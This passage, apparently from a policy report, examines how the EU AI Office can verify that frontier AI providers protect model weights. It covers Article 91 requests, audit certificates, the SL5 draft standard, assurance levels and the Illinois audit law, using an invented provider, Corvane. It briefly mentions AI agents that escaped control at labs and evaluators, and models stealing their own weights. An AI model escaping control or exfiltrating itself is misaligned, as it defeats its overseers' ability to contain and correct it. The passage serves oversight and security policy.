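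The power is weaker for systems further from the model. Hosting infrastructure doesn't obviously include a researcher's laptop, the helpdesk, the office network or a forgotten copy of the model on a cluster that isn't used for hosting, though thieves would use those routes. The AI Office might argue that it can't assess how well a model is protected without examining the routes to it. A provider could answer that an implementing regulation only fills in the details of Article 92 and can't turn an evaluation of a model into a penetration test of a company. The provider's argument looks stronger for the office network, and the AI Office's looks stronger for the servers that hold the weights.

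Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 gives officials the right to enter a building, and the implementing regulation doesn't add one. The regulation describes access through technical means and sets a time limit for providing it.

Other EU laws include such a power. Under Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms, the Commission can inspect the premises of a very large platform, examine and copy its records, seal rooms, and demand explanations of its IT systems and algorithms. The AI Act now gives the AI Office a similar power over some AI systems. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, Article 75a lets the office inspect premises and interview people when it investigates systems under its exclusive supervision, including those a provider builds on its own model.

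If Corvane sells a chatbot based on C3, officials can visit its offices to check whether the chatbot follows the rules for AI systems, but they have no stated power to visit the data centre to check how Corvane protects C3. This difference seems deliberate, since lawmakers added the inspection power to one part of the Act and not the other.

The difference matters less in practice because many of the data centres are outside Europe. EU officials can't enter a building in Texas without American consent, whatever EU law provides. They can still use Article 91 to ask for door logs, guard rosters, camera footage or the report of a physical break-in test. The provider chooses what to send, but it risks a fine if the material is misleading. A provider can also invite officials to visit, and one with good security has good reason to do so.

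The Commission's evaluations create security risks. The Commission may require a provider to switch off any logging that would track officials' access, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential, because a provider that could watch the tests might adjust its behaviour. But without logs of access to the weights, the provider can't easily tell an official from an intruder using the official's account. Corvane should ask for a narrow exception to its logging, with a separate account, fixed hours and a record that the Commission keeps.

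The regulation also requires the Commission to consider an outside expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership and staff. The Commission must also assess the expert's information security.

### Providers that haven't signed

Most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code, according to the European Commission. The others, including Meta if it offers such a model in the EU, don't have to send the AI Office a Model Report in the Code's form, but the powers in Articles 91 to 93 and 101 apply to them equally.

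In its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission suggested that a provider that has not signed the Code could compare its own measures with the Code and explain the differences. It also warned that non-signatories might get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about them. For security, the comparison would look much like the list in Measure 7.3(3), with an added column for the company's alternative measures.

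A non-signatory's one advantage is that it hasn't accepted the Code's minimum set of attackers to protect against, so it could argue that adequate protection requires less than stopping ten professionals with EUR 1 million. It would have to justify that to officials who have read about its competitors' security measures.

Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act, according to Wilson Sonsini. Until then, the AI Office may have little to enforce if someone steals one of these models, although the provider may be protecting it with the same systems as its newer ones.

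### The first requests for information

The Commission used Article 91 for the first time in late August 2026, a few weeks after the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic became public. Accounts differ on the date and on what the Commission asked.

The AI Office sent the requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler founded a firm that represents model providers in the EU, so he was well placed to know. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had used its powers that week, which is consistent with 24 August, a Monday. Mondaq's date of 29 August must be wrong, since the press had already covered the requests by then. It may come from the weekend when Commission vice-president Virkkunen posted about them on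 LinkedIn, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

The substantive disagreement is over which requests the figure of "more than 30" companies covers. Euractiv and Mondaq wrote that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies about copyright, and had sent security questions to some developers separately. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave the figure for both subjects together, saying that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies "in two main areas", according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that he named the areas as the safety and security of models, and copyright.

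The spokesman's version is more reliable, so the figure is a total and doesn't mean that 30 companies had to explain how they guard their weights. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, which suggests a smaller group. The Commission hasn't published the group's size or named anyone in it. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the recipients were in the US, Europe and Asia, and Arab48 reported that they included Chinese companies.

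The questions aren't public either, but Virkkunen described them to Euractiv. The Commission asked whether the developers had good cybersecurity and physical protection, and above all how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

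These are sensible subjects, and they include theft by AI, which a bank's security team would not have asked about ten years ago. She describes the outsiders as people who evaluate models. She didn't mention independent security reviews or red-team results, although the letters may have covered them.

She also said that the Commission had sent the requests to only some providers because it was already in close dialogue with others. A company that received no request may therefore have been more open than one that did, or may just have been talking to officials already.

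The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. In some EU procedures, including, according to Mondaq, the one for AI systems under Article 75, a company may ignore a simple request and has to answer only a formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction. It requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to. Euractiv reports that the Commission sends a second request before a company risks a fine for not answering, but Corvane shouldn't rely on that.

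### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic follow-up questions about incidents involving their agents. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which relays a Euronews report, the Commission considered the companies' voluntary information insufficient. The new questions covered nearly the same subjects as those in August (security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models), but now in relation to known failures.

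An official who knows about a specific failure can ask much more precise questions than "How do you prevent theft?", which allows an answer as vague as Corvane's weak entry. For example, the official can ask who decided on 27 June to let the test continue, and what they knew.

The AI Office's scientific panel of 60 independent experts met on 9 October, and Punto Informatico reported that the office sent the questions on the panel's advice. Virkkunen also mentioned agents that had escaped control at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent model evaluators, so incidents can also start at the organisations that check for them.

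Hardwareluxx's word "investigation" suggests more than the Commission had done. The Commission sends requests before it decides whether to open formal proceedings, and it had found no breach and imposed no penalty when the article was written. It wasn't public whether the October letters were simple requests or formal decisions.

Arab48 reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies to its August requests from more than 30 companies. The first requests had gone out only seven weeks earlier. In December Mätzler wrote that the requests had ended a cooperative period, and that the AI Office now expected providers to have used the past year to prepare. For security, a provider should have a written assurance case before it releases a model, so that it can send the case, its latest test reports and its list of open weaknesses without writing anything new.

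### Who does the checking

The AI Office had more than 140 staff before enforcement began, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Virkkunen gave these figures in reply to a member of the European Parliament who asked whether the EU had the expertise to enforce the rules.

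A rough calculation suggests that the office could manage to read the files. Suppose ten providers each release six models a year, as Corvane does, so that the office receives 60 Model Reports. If an official needs three weeks to read the security part of each one and question the provider, that makes 180 weeks of work, or about four full-time people. A review like Corvane's, with four people working for perhaps eight weeks, would add 32 person-weeks per provider, or about seven more people for ten providers. The safety unit also has to deal with biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, so it couldn't easily spare 11 people. Finding them might still be possible, though, and the lack of any right to visit is a bigger obstacle than staffing.

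The AI Office can also get outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, who will support work on model testing and evaluation. It also described a tool through which people who work with providers can report violations securely. For security, the tool may be more useful than another expert, because the engineer who copied C3 to a forgotten cluster knows about a copy that no Model Report will list. Companies that build products on another provider's model can also complain to the Commission about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which include the security duty, though they seldom see how the provider protects the weights.

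Before August the office depended on the companies' goodwill. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in March 2026 an official said larger providers had been hesitant to share information. *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* (The Decoder) reported that in May OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement on access. When journalists asked how the Commission would keep such access from falling into the wrong hands, its spokesman gave no specifics. The Commission can now compel access, so it needs a better answer. The office may demand the weights of every leading model, and it would have to protect them against the same thieves as the providers do.

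The EU also plans to build its own capacity to evaluate models. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced a call to set up this capacity and expected it to operate in 2027. The capacity will cover cybersecurity and support the AI Office by strengthening outside assessment of AI capabilities and risks. These model tests can help the office judge whether a provider's Security Goal is high enough, but the announcement includes no plan for people to test whether the provider meets it.

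## What existing certificates, standards and audit schemes can show

Large AI developers already hold security certificates, because many business customers ask for one before buying. A provider will probably offer the AI Office, or its own board, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type 2 report and perhaps an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Each involves an outside auditor, which makes it more credible than the company's own account. But their designers had ordinary companies in mind, and a provider can obtain all three without specifying which attackers it can withstand.

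### What the auditors examine

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. A company chooses which part of its business the certificate will cover, assesses the risks there and picks measures to address them. It then compares its choices with 93 measures in an annex to the standard and justifies leaving any of them out. An auditor from an accredited certification body reads documents, interviews staff and samples records. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year.

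A SOC 2 report contains the opinion of a licensed accounting firm, which works under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The audited company describes one of its systems and the promises it makes to customers about that system. A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers their operation, usually over three to twelve months. A Type 2 report is the most informative of these documents because it lists the accountants' tests and the failures they found. The list is worth reading because the accountants can still give a favourable opinion if the failures weren't serious enough to prevent one.

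ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how a company manages AI, including its policies, data, suppliers and assessment of how AI systems affect people. Certification works much as it does for ISO/IEC 27001. A provider could earn this certificate with good procedures for studying its chatbot's effects on users, even if the auditor never looked at the servers that hold the weights.

| Document | Who examines | Scope | Period | What it leaves open about theft |
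|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Accredited certification body | Whatever part of the business the company chose | Three years, with yearly checks | Whether the chosen measures would stop a capable attacker |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Licensed accounting firm | The system the company described | Usually 3 to 12 past months | Whether an attacker could get around controls that worked as designed |
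| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Accredited certification body | The AI activities the company chose | Three years, with yearly checks | Almost everything |

None of the three requires a simulated attack on the company. The accountants' guidance for SOC 2 mentions penetration testing as one way a company might check its controls, but sets no minimum for the testers' skill or time.

A control such as staff vetting can pass an audit and still fail against a strong attacker. Screening new employees is one of the 93 measures in ISO/IEC 27001, and an ordinary background check will usually satisfy an auditor. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that such checks may not be enough for AI companies, because states seek access by recruiting insiders and by deceiving companies that hire remote workers. If an auditor samples 25 employees at Corvane, the invented provider, and finds a completed check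 for each, the control passes, even though one of the 25 could be a spy with a false identity.

These documents are better evidence about routine work. Corvane can use a SOC 2 report to support the claim that people who leave lose their accounts within a day, and save its red team's time for harder questions. The documents also help with the part of the Model Report that covers alignment with international standards.

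There is no data to show whether certified companies have fewer models stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

### A valid certificate that misses the weights

Suppose that on 15 January 2027 Corvane's security chief shows the board an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that runs until June 2029 and a favourable SOC 2 Type 2 report for April to September 2026. Both cover Corvane's customer platform, which runs in a product cloud and serves C2, an older model. The weights of C3, which goes on the market in April, are on a research cluster. Corvane left the cluster out of scope because no customer uses it and the researchers didn't want to document every change they made.

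| System | Weights stored there | ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | SOC 2 Type 2 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product cloud | C2 | Covered | Covered, April to September 2026 |
| Research cluster | Every version of C3, including one without safeguards | Not covered | Not covered |
| Backup storage run by a supplier | C2 and C3 | Only how Corvane manages the supplier | Left to the supplier's own report |

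The accountants checked 25 former employees and found that Corvane had closed all their product cloud accounts within a day. Nobody made the same check on the research cluster. When Corvane's own staff look in January, they find 140 accounts, 31 of which belong to people who have left or changed jobs. Each of those accounts can read C3. The certificate is still valid and the SOC 2 report is still accurate, but neither supports Corvane's claim that criminals can't copy C3.

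When Corvane releases C3 in April, one copy will move to the product cloud and so come within the certificate's scope. The version without safeguards will stay on the research cluster along with the first snapshots of C4.

The SOC 2 report also leaves a gap in time, because its period ends on 30 September, 107 days before the board meeting. Companies often cover such a gap with a "bridge letter", an unaudited statement from managers that nothing important has changed since the report.

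Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this kind of error "boundary mismatch". A company may protect its public interface well but leave its training systems or weight storage exposed, so an audit of the interface alone would make the company look safer than it is. They add that at least two leading AI companies have had intellectual property related to AI research stolen.

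A board member can find the problem in an hour by asking for the certificate's scope statement and the SOC 2 report's system description and comparing them with Corvane's register of copies. These documents provide no evidence about any location on the register that is outside their scope. Corvane could also bring the research cluster into scope. Auditors would then have a good chance of finding the 31 old accounts, but they still wouldn't test whether ten professionals could break in.

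### Standards and certification in the EU

As of December 2026, the EU has no standard or certificate that a provider could use to prove it meets its security duty under Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act.

A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's official standards bodies, is writing AI standards. The European Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. One draft, on cybersecurity, covers whether a finished system resists attacks such as poisoned training data, so an auditor couldn't use it to judge Corvane's research cluster. The work is also late, and the Commission gave the delay as a reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

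Article 40 of the Act requires the Commission to request standards that cover, "as applicable", the duties of providers of general-purpose models. Compliance with a harmonised standard on security would give these providers the presumption of conformity they currently lack. ETSI, a European standards body, has published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems (EN 304 223). Providers can cite them as guidance, but they aren't a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

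Under a separate law, the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, the EU can create certification schemes for technology products, services and processes. The first scheme has been open to applicants since February 2025 and covers products such as security chips. A scheme for cloud services has been in preparation since 2020. Corvane could buy certified hardware to store its decryption keys, but the certificate would be decent evidence about the hardware and almost none about who can use the keys.

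Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system certified under these schemes is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the certificate covers them. Article 55 has no such rule for general-purpose models.

In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would let organisations certify their "cyber posture", meaning the security of the whole organisation and not just of a product. Such a certificate would be much closer to what a provider has to prove. But lawmakers have to adopt the revision before anyone can write a scheme under it, and a scheme that also suits hospitals and ports would probably require far less than a leading AI developer needs. The Commission's July 2026 action plan on AI and cybersecurity, as announced, includes guidance on access to advanced models and a secure platform for testing AI, but no certification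 for model developers.

### Standards built on RAND's levels

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed draft standard written specifically for AI developers. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that started in March 2025, published it in March 2026 as version 0.1, a "preliminary draft". The task force wants developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

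The draft is an overlay on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute. An overlay lists what an organisation has to add or change for a particular purpose. A company that already uses the catalogue can therefore adopt the draft more easily, but an auditor couldn't use the draft alone. The draft mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, and Thiergart and colleagues write that many other controls are necessary.

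Thiergart and colleagues' main idea is to keep the weights in isolated "enclaves" inside a network with no outside connections. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow a thief even if every other defence failed. Staff would need another person's approval for critical operations on the most sensitive models. Moving large amounts of data between enclaves would require encrypted physical media, which might rule out training one model across distant sites. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their open questions. They also don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. They leave measures aimed specifically at a model that tries to steal itself for a later version.

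The weakest part of the draft, as a basis for assurance, is that a company could accredit its own buildings. The physical rules come from the American standard for rooms that hold classified information. In adapting them, Thiergart and colleagues make the company's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, the accrediting authority. Brundage and colleagues describe what self-certification led to in aviation. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing certified 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts itself, and 39 per cent of the Boeing staff surveyed perceived "undue pressure" from managers. Requiring an outside accreditor in a later version of the draft would fix this weakness without changing any of the technical rules.

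The draft's acknowledgements include security chiefs and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, who don't necessarily endorse it. Their help makes the rules more practical but also gives companies a say in the standard that might one day apply to them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists data-centre operators, chip providers and national security officials among the other participants.

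The draft standard covers defence against the strongest states, and it is unfinished. An EU provider that has to defend itself against the criminal group described in the Code has no comparable standard to follow.

NIST is also writing voluntary overlays for the security of AI systems, one use case at a time. The *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that the organisation already has the controls NIST recommends for systems of "moderate" impact. The SL5 draft builds on baselines as strict as NIST's more demanding set for high-impact systems.

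Several authors want governments to go further. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls on NIST to write voluntary standards for frontier AI developers, covering access controls, approval by several people and monitoring for insider threats. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national effort to reach that level. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies first report their protections to the government, which could later write them into rules and tighten them as models improve.

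### Audits with graded levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that outsiders with deep access to confidential material audit the whole developer, including its information security. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched a non-profit institute called AVERI to promote such audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how confident the auditor is in a conclusion. RAND's levels measure how strong an attacker the company can withstand, so an audit at a high AAL could still conclude that a company's security is poor.

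| Level | Length and rough cost | What it could show about the weights | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Very little, because auditors mainly test one AI system and trust what the company tells them | Possible now |
| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Basic security failures in the areas the auditors sample | Early to mid-2026 |
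| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Whether all the important security measures work as described | Possibly early 2027, with early investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, even if the company tries to deceive the auditors | Possibly late 2027, with early investment |

Auditors at the highest level would also make unannounced inspections and test hardware for tampering. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier system and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An EU provider that followed this advice would learn about its security only from audits at AAL-2 or above.

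The proposal is much clearer about how thoroughly auditors should investigate than about what standard a company should meet. Auditors would compare a company with its own policies, regulations and industry best practice, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria exist yet. A team working at AAL-3 might therefore establish beyond reasonable doubt that Corvane reviews access to its model weights every six months, as its policy requires, but be unable to say whether six months is too long.

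They also propose that a certificate should lapse automatically when an important assumption behind it no longer holds. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can remain valid between yearly audits while a provider opens a data centre and trains a new model. Under their rule, Corvane would list the conditions for its certificate, such as "all copies of C3 are on these two systems", and would have to tell the auditor if C3 was copied to a third system.

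### Audit laws and agreements in the United States

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that these developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify. California and New York also have frontier AI laws, but neither required independent audits as of July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois requirement as a move from transparency to verification.

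The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed version of SB 315 that preceded the final text, provides for audits that cover some, but not all, aspects of security. A developer is large if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and its group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties and assesses its internal controls.

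The auditor applies "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which govern how to carry out an audit. No security standard is named, so the auditor largely checks the developer against its own framework. This makes vague promises safer for developers than precise ones. If Corvane broke its promise to limit access to 25 people, it would have to explain the deviation in a published report, but a competitor that promised only "appropriate access restrictions" would probably pass.

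The engrossed text also bars an auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and forbids payments that depend on the audit's result. The lead auditor signs the report. The theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury, so a theft that causes neither wouldn't have to be reported to the state. The EU Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches applies whether or not anyone is killed or injured.

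Illinois requires developers to publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, though the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. If the developer also sells its model in Europe, the European Commission can probably request the full report under Article 91 of the AI Act.

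California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private organisations certify developers under plans approved by the state's attorney general. Certified developers would have had some legal protection if a certified model caused harm. AB 1405, another Californian bill from 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct, but would not require developers to hire an auditor. DLA Piper says independent audits are under consideration in a federal discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act".

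On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that no law enforces. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

| Regime | Status | Is security in scope? | Criteria for the auditor |
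|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Proposed in January 2026 | Yes, including theft of weights | Company policies, regulations and best practice; no accepted detailed criteria |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Yes, for unreleased weights | The Act and the developer's own framework |
| California SB 813 | Bill introduced in 2025 | Would depend on the certifier's plan | The certifier's approved plan |
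| California AB 1405 | Bill introduced in 2025 | Would regulate auditors, not the subject of audits | None of its own |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Not clear from press reports | Not clear from press reports |

### Whether AI developers need their own scheme

A dedicated scheme would set security criteria for AI developers, license auditors and make their conclusions comparable. It could be an EU harmonised standard with certification, a law like that of Illinois with proper criteria, or something in between. Brundage and colleagues support such a scheme and want it to include an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. *AI Integrity* recommends that NIST's standards stay voluntary and give clear guidance "without imposing rigid mandates". Most of the serious objections below come from supporters of a scheme, who raise them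 as problems to solve.

A scheme would help because outsiders can compare little about developers' security today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers commit to protecting their weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Corvane's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a competitor's could cover completely different parts of each business. A scheme could set the same scope for everyone, such as every system that holds a copy of the weights. That scope alone would have exposed the problem with Corvane's research cluster.

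It could also set a pass mark, so that the AI Office would no longer have to argue with each provider about what counts as adequate and providers would know in advance what would satisfy the regulator.

Supporters also want auditors to face consequences. An accounting firm that signs a careless SOC 2 report can lose its licence, and a certification body can lose its accreditation. Nobody licenses the companies that review AI developers' security under the Code. Brundage and colleagues point to the US body that inspects the auditors of listed companies, created after the collapse of Enron, which had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about as much for consulting as for auditing.

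The most important objection for security is that standards change more slowly than attackers do. Brundage and colleagues warn that traditional standards take years to update, while AI capabilities can change within months. Corvane, with six releases a year, would release twelve models during a two-year revision. They reply that the goals in a standard can last while the methods change. A security standard could fix the attacker's team size and budget, and a small committee could update the list of required testing tools and AI models every few months.

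Companies may also work to pass the audit rather than to prevent theft. Brundage and colleagues note that inspectors in US financial auditing have repeatedly raised concerns about box-checking approaches that can miss systemic problems. They recommend that audits include active attacks as well as lists of controls. For instance, a scheme could give five testers a staff account and twelve weeks to export a provider's decoy file, and fail the provider if they succeeded.

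But if a provider's right to sell its model depended on passing a red-team test, it would have a strong reason to hire weak testers or keep them away from its most vulnerable systems. The ECB's red-team tests of banks have no pass or fail, and the people involved can treat a successful attack as something to learn from. A scheme with a pass mark would need to choose the testers itself. It would probably also have to let a provider fail, fix the weaknesses and try again without losing its place on the market, at least if nobody had exploited them.

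There is a shortage of auditors, but it may be smaller than it looks. Even if ten providers each needed five auditors for 17 weeks a year, about 19 people working full time could do the work, and the EU could find that many. The difficulty is finding people who know both AI clusters and how intruders work, and who don't already depend on the companies. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the Illinois timetable leaves roughly a year and a half to build up the expertise. Brundage and colleagues are more optimistic for security than for other risks, because an established industry of penetration testers already exists.

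Auditors that work only for AI providers would find it hard to be financially independent because they would have few clients. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's income is often seen as a threat to the auditor's independence. If there are ten providers and a firm audits all of them but nobody else, at least one must supply 10 per cent or more of its income. If two such firms audit five providers each, both have at least one client that supplies 20 per cent or more. More competition between specialist auditors would therefore make each one more dependent on its clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher for AI or that auditors should also work for other clients, and they want research into ways to pay auditors other than through the companies they audit.

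Developers feel the secrecy objection most directly. An auditor who had examined ten providers would know the weaknesses of all ten, and would be a better target for a spy than any one of them. Brundage and colleagues mention the concern that secrets could leak between companies that share an auditor. They propose on-site review and company-issued devices in response, and the engrossed Illinois text lets developers ban note-taking, copying and the removal of material. These measures protect files, but auditors would still remember what they saw. A scheme could limit each person to two providers, which would reduce what one disloyal auditor could reveal but require more qualified people.

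The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, takes a more cautious position. In the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), its members describe outside assessments as useful "where appropriate" and as a complement to internal safety processes, not a replacement. Brundage and colleagues agree that audits don't replace internal work, so this point doesn't count against a scheme. The disagreement is over who decides when an outside assessment is appropriate. The Code's rule on security reviews lets the provider decide, which the Illinois law doesn't allow.

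The AI Office could get some of the benefits of a scheme without waiting for one. It could publish a one-page form on which every provider lists the systems that hold its weights, the certificates and tests that cover each one, and the date of the latest test. Corvane's form, for example, would list no certificates or tests for its research cluster. The form would need no pass mark or licensed auditors, and it would give a thief no useful details beyond those already in the Model Report.
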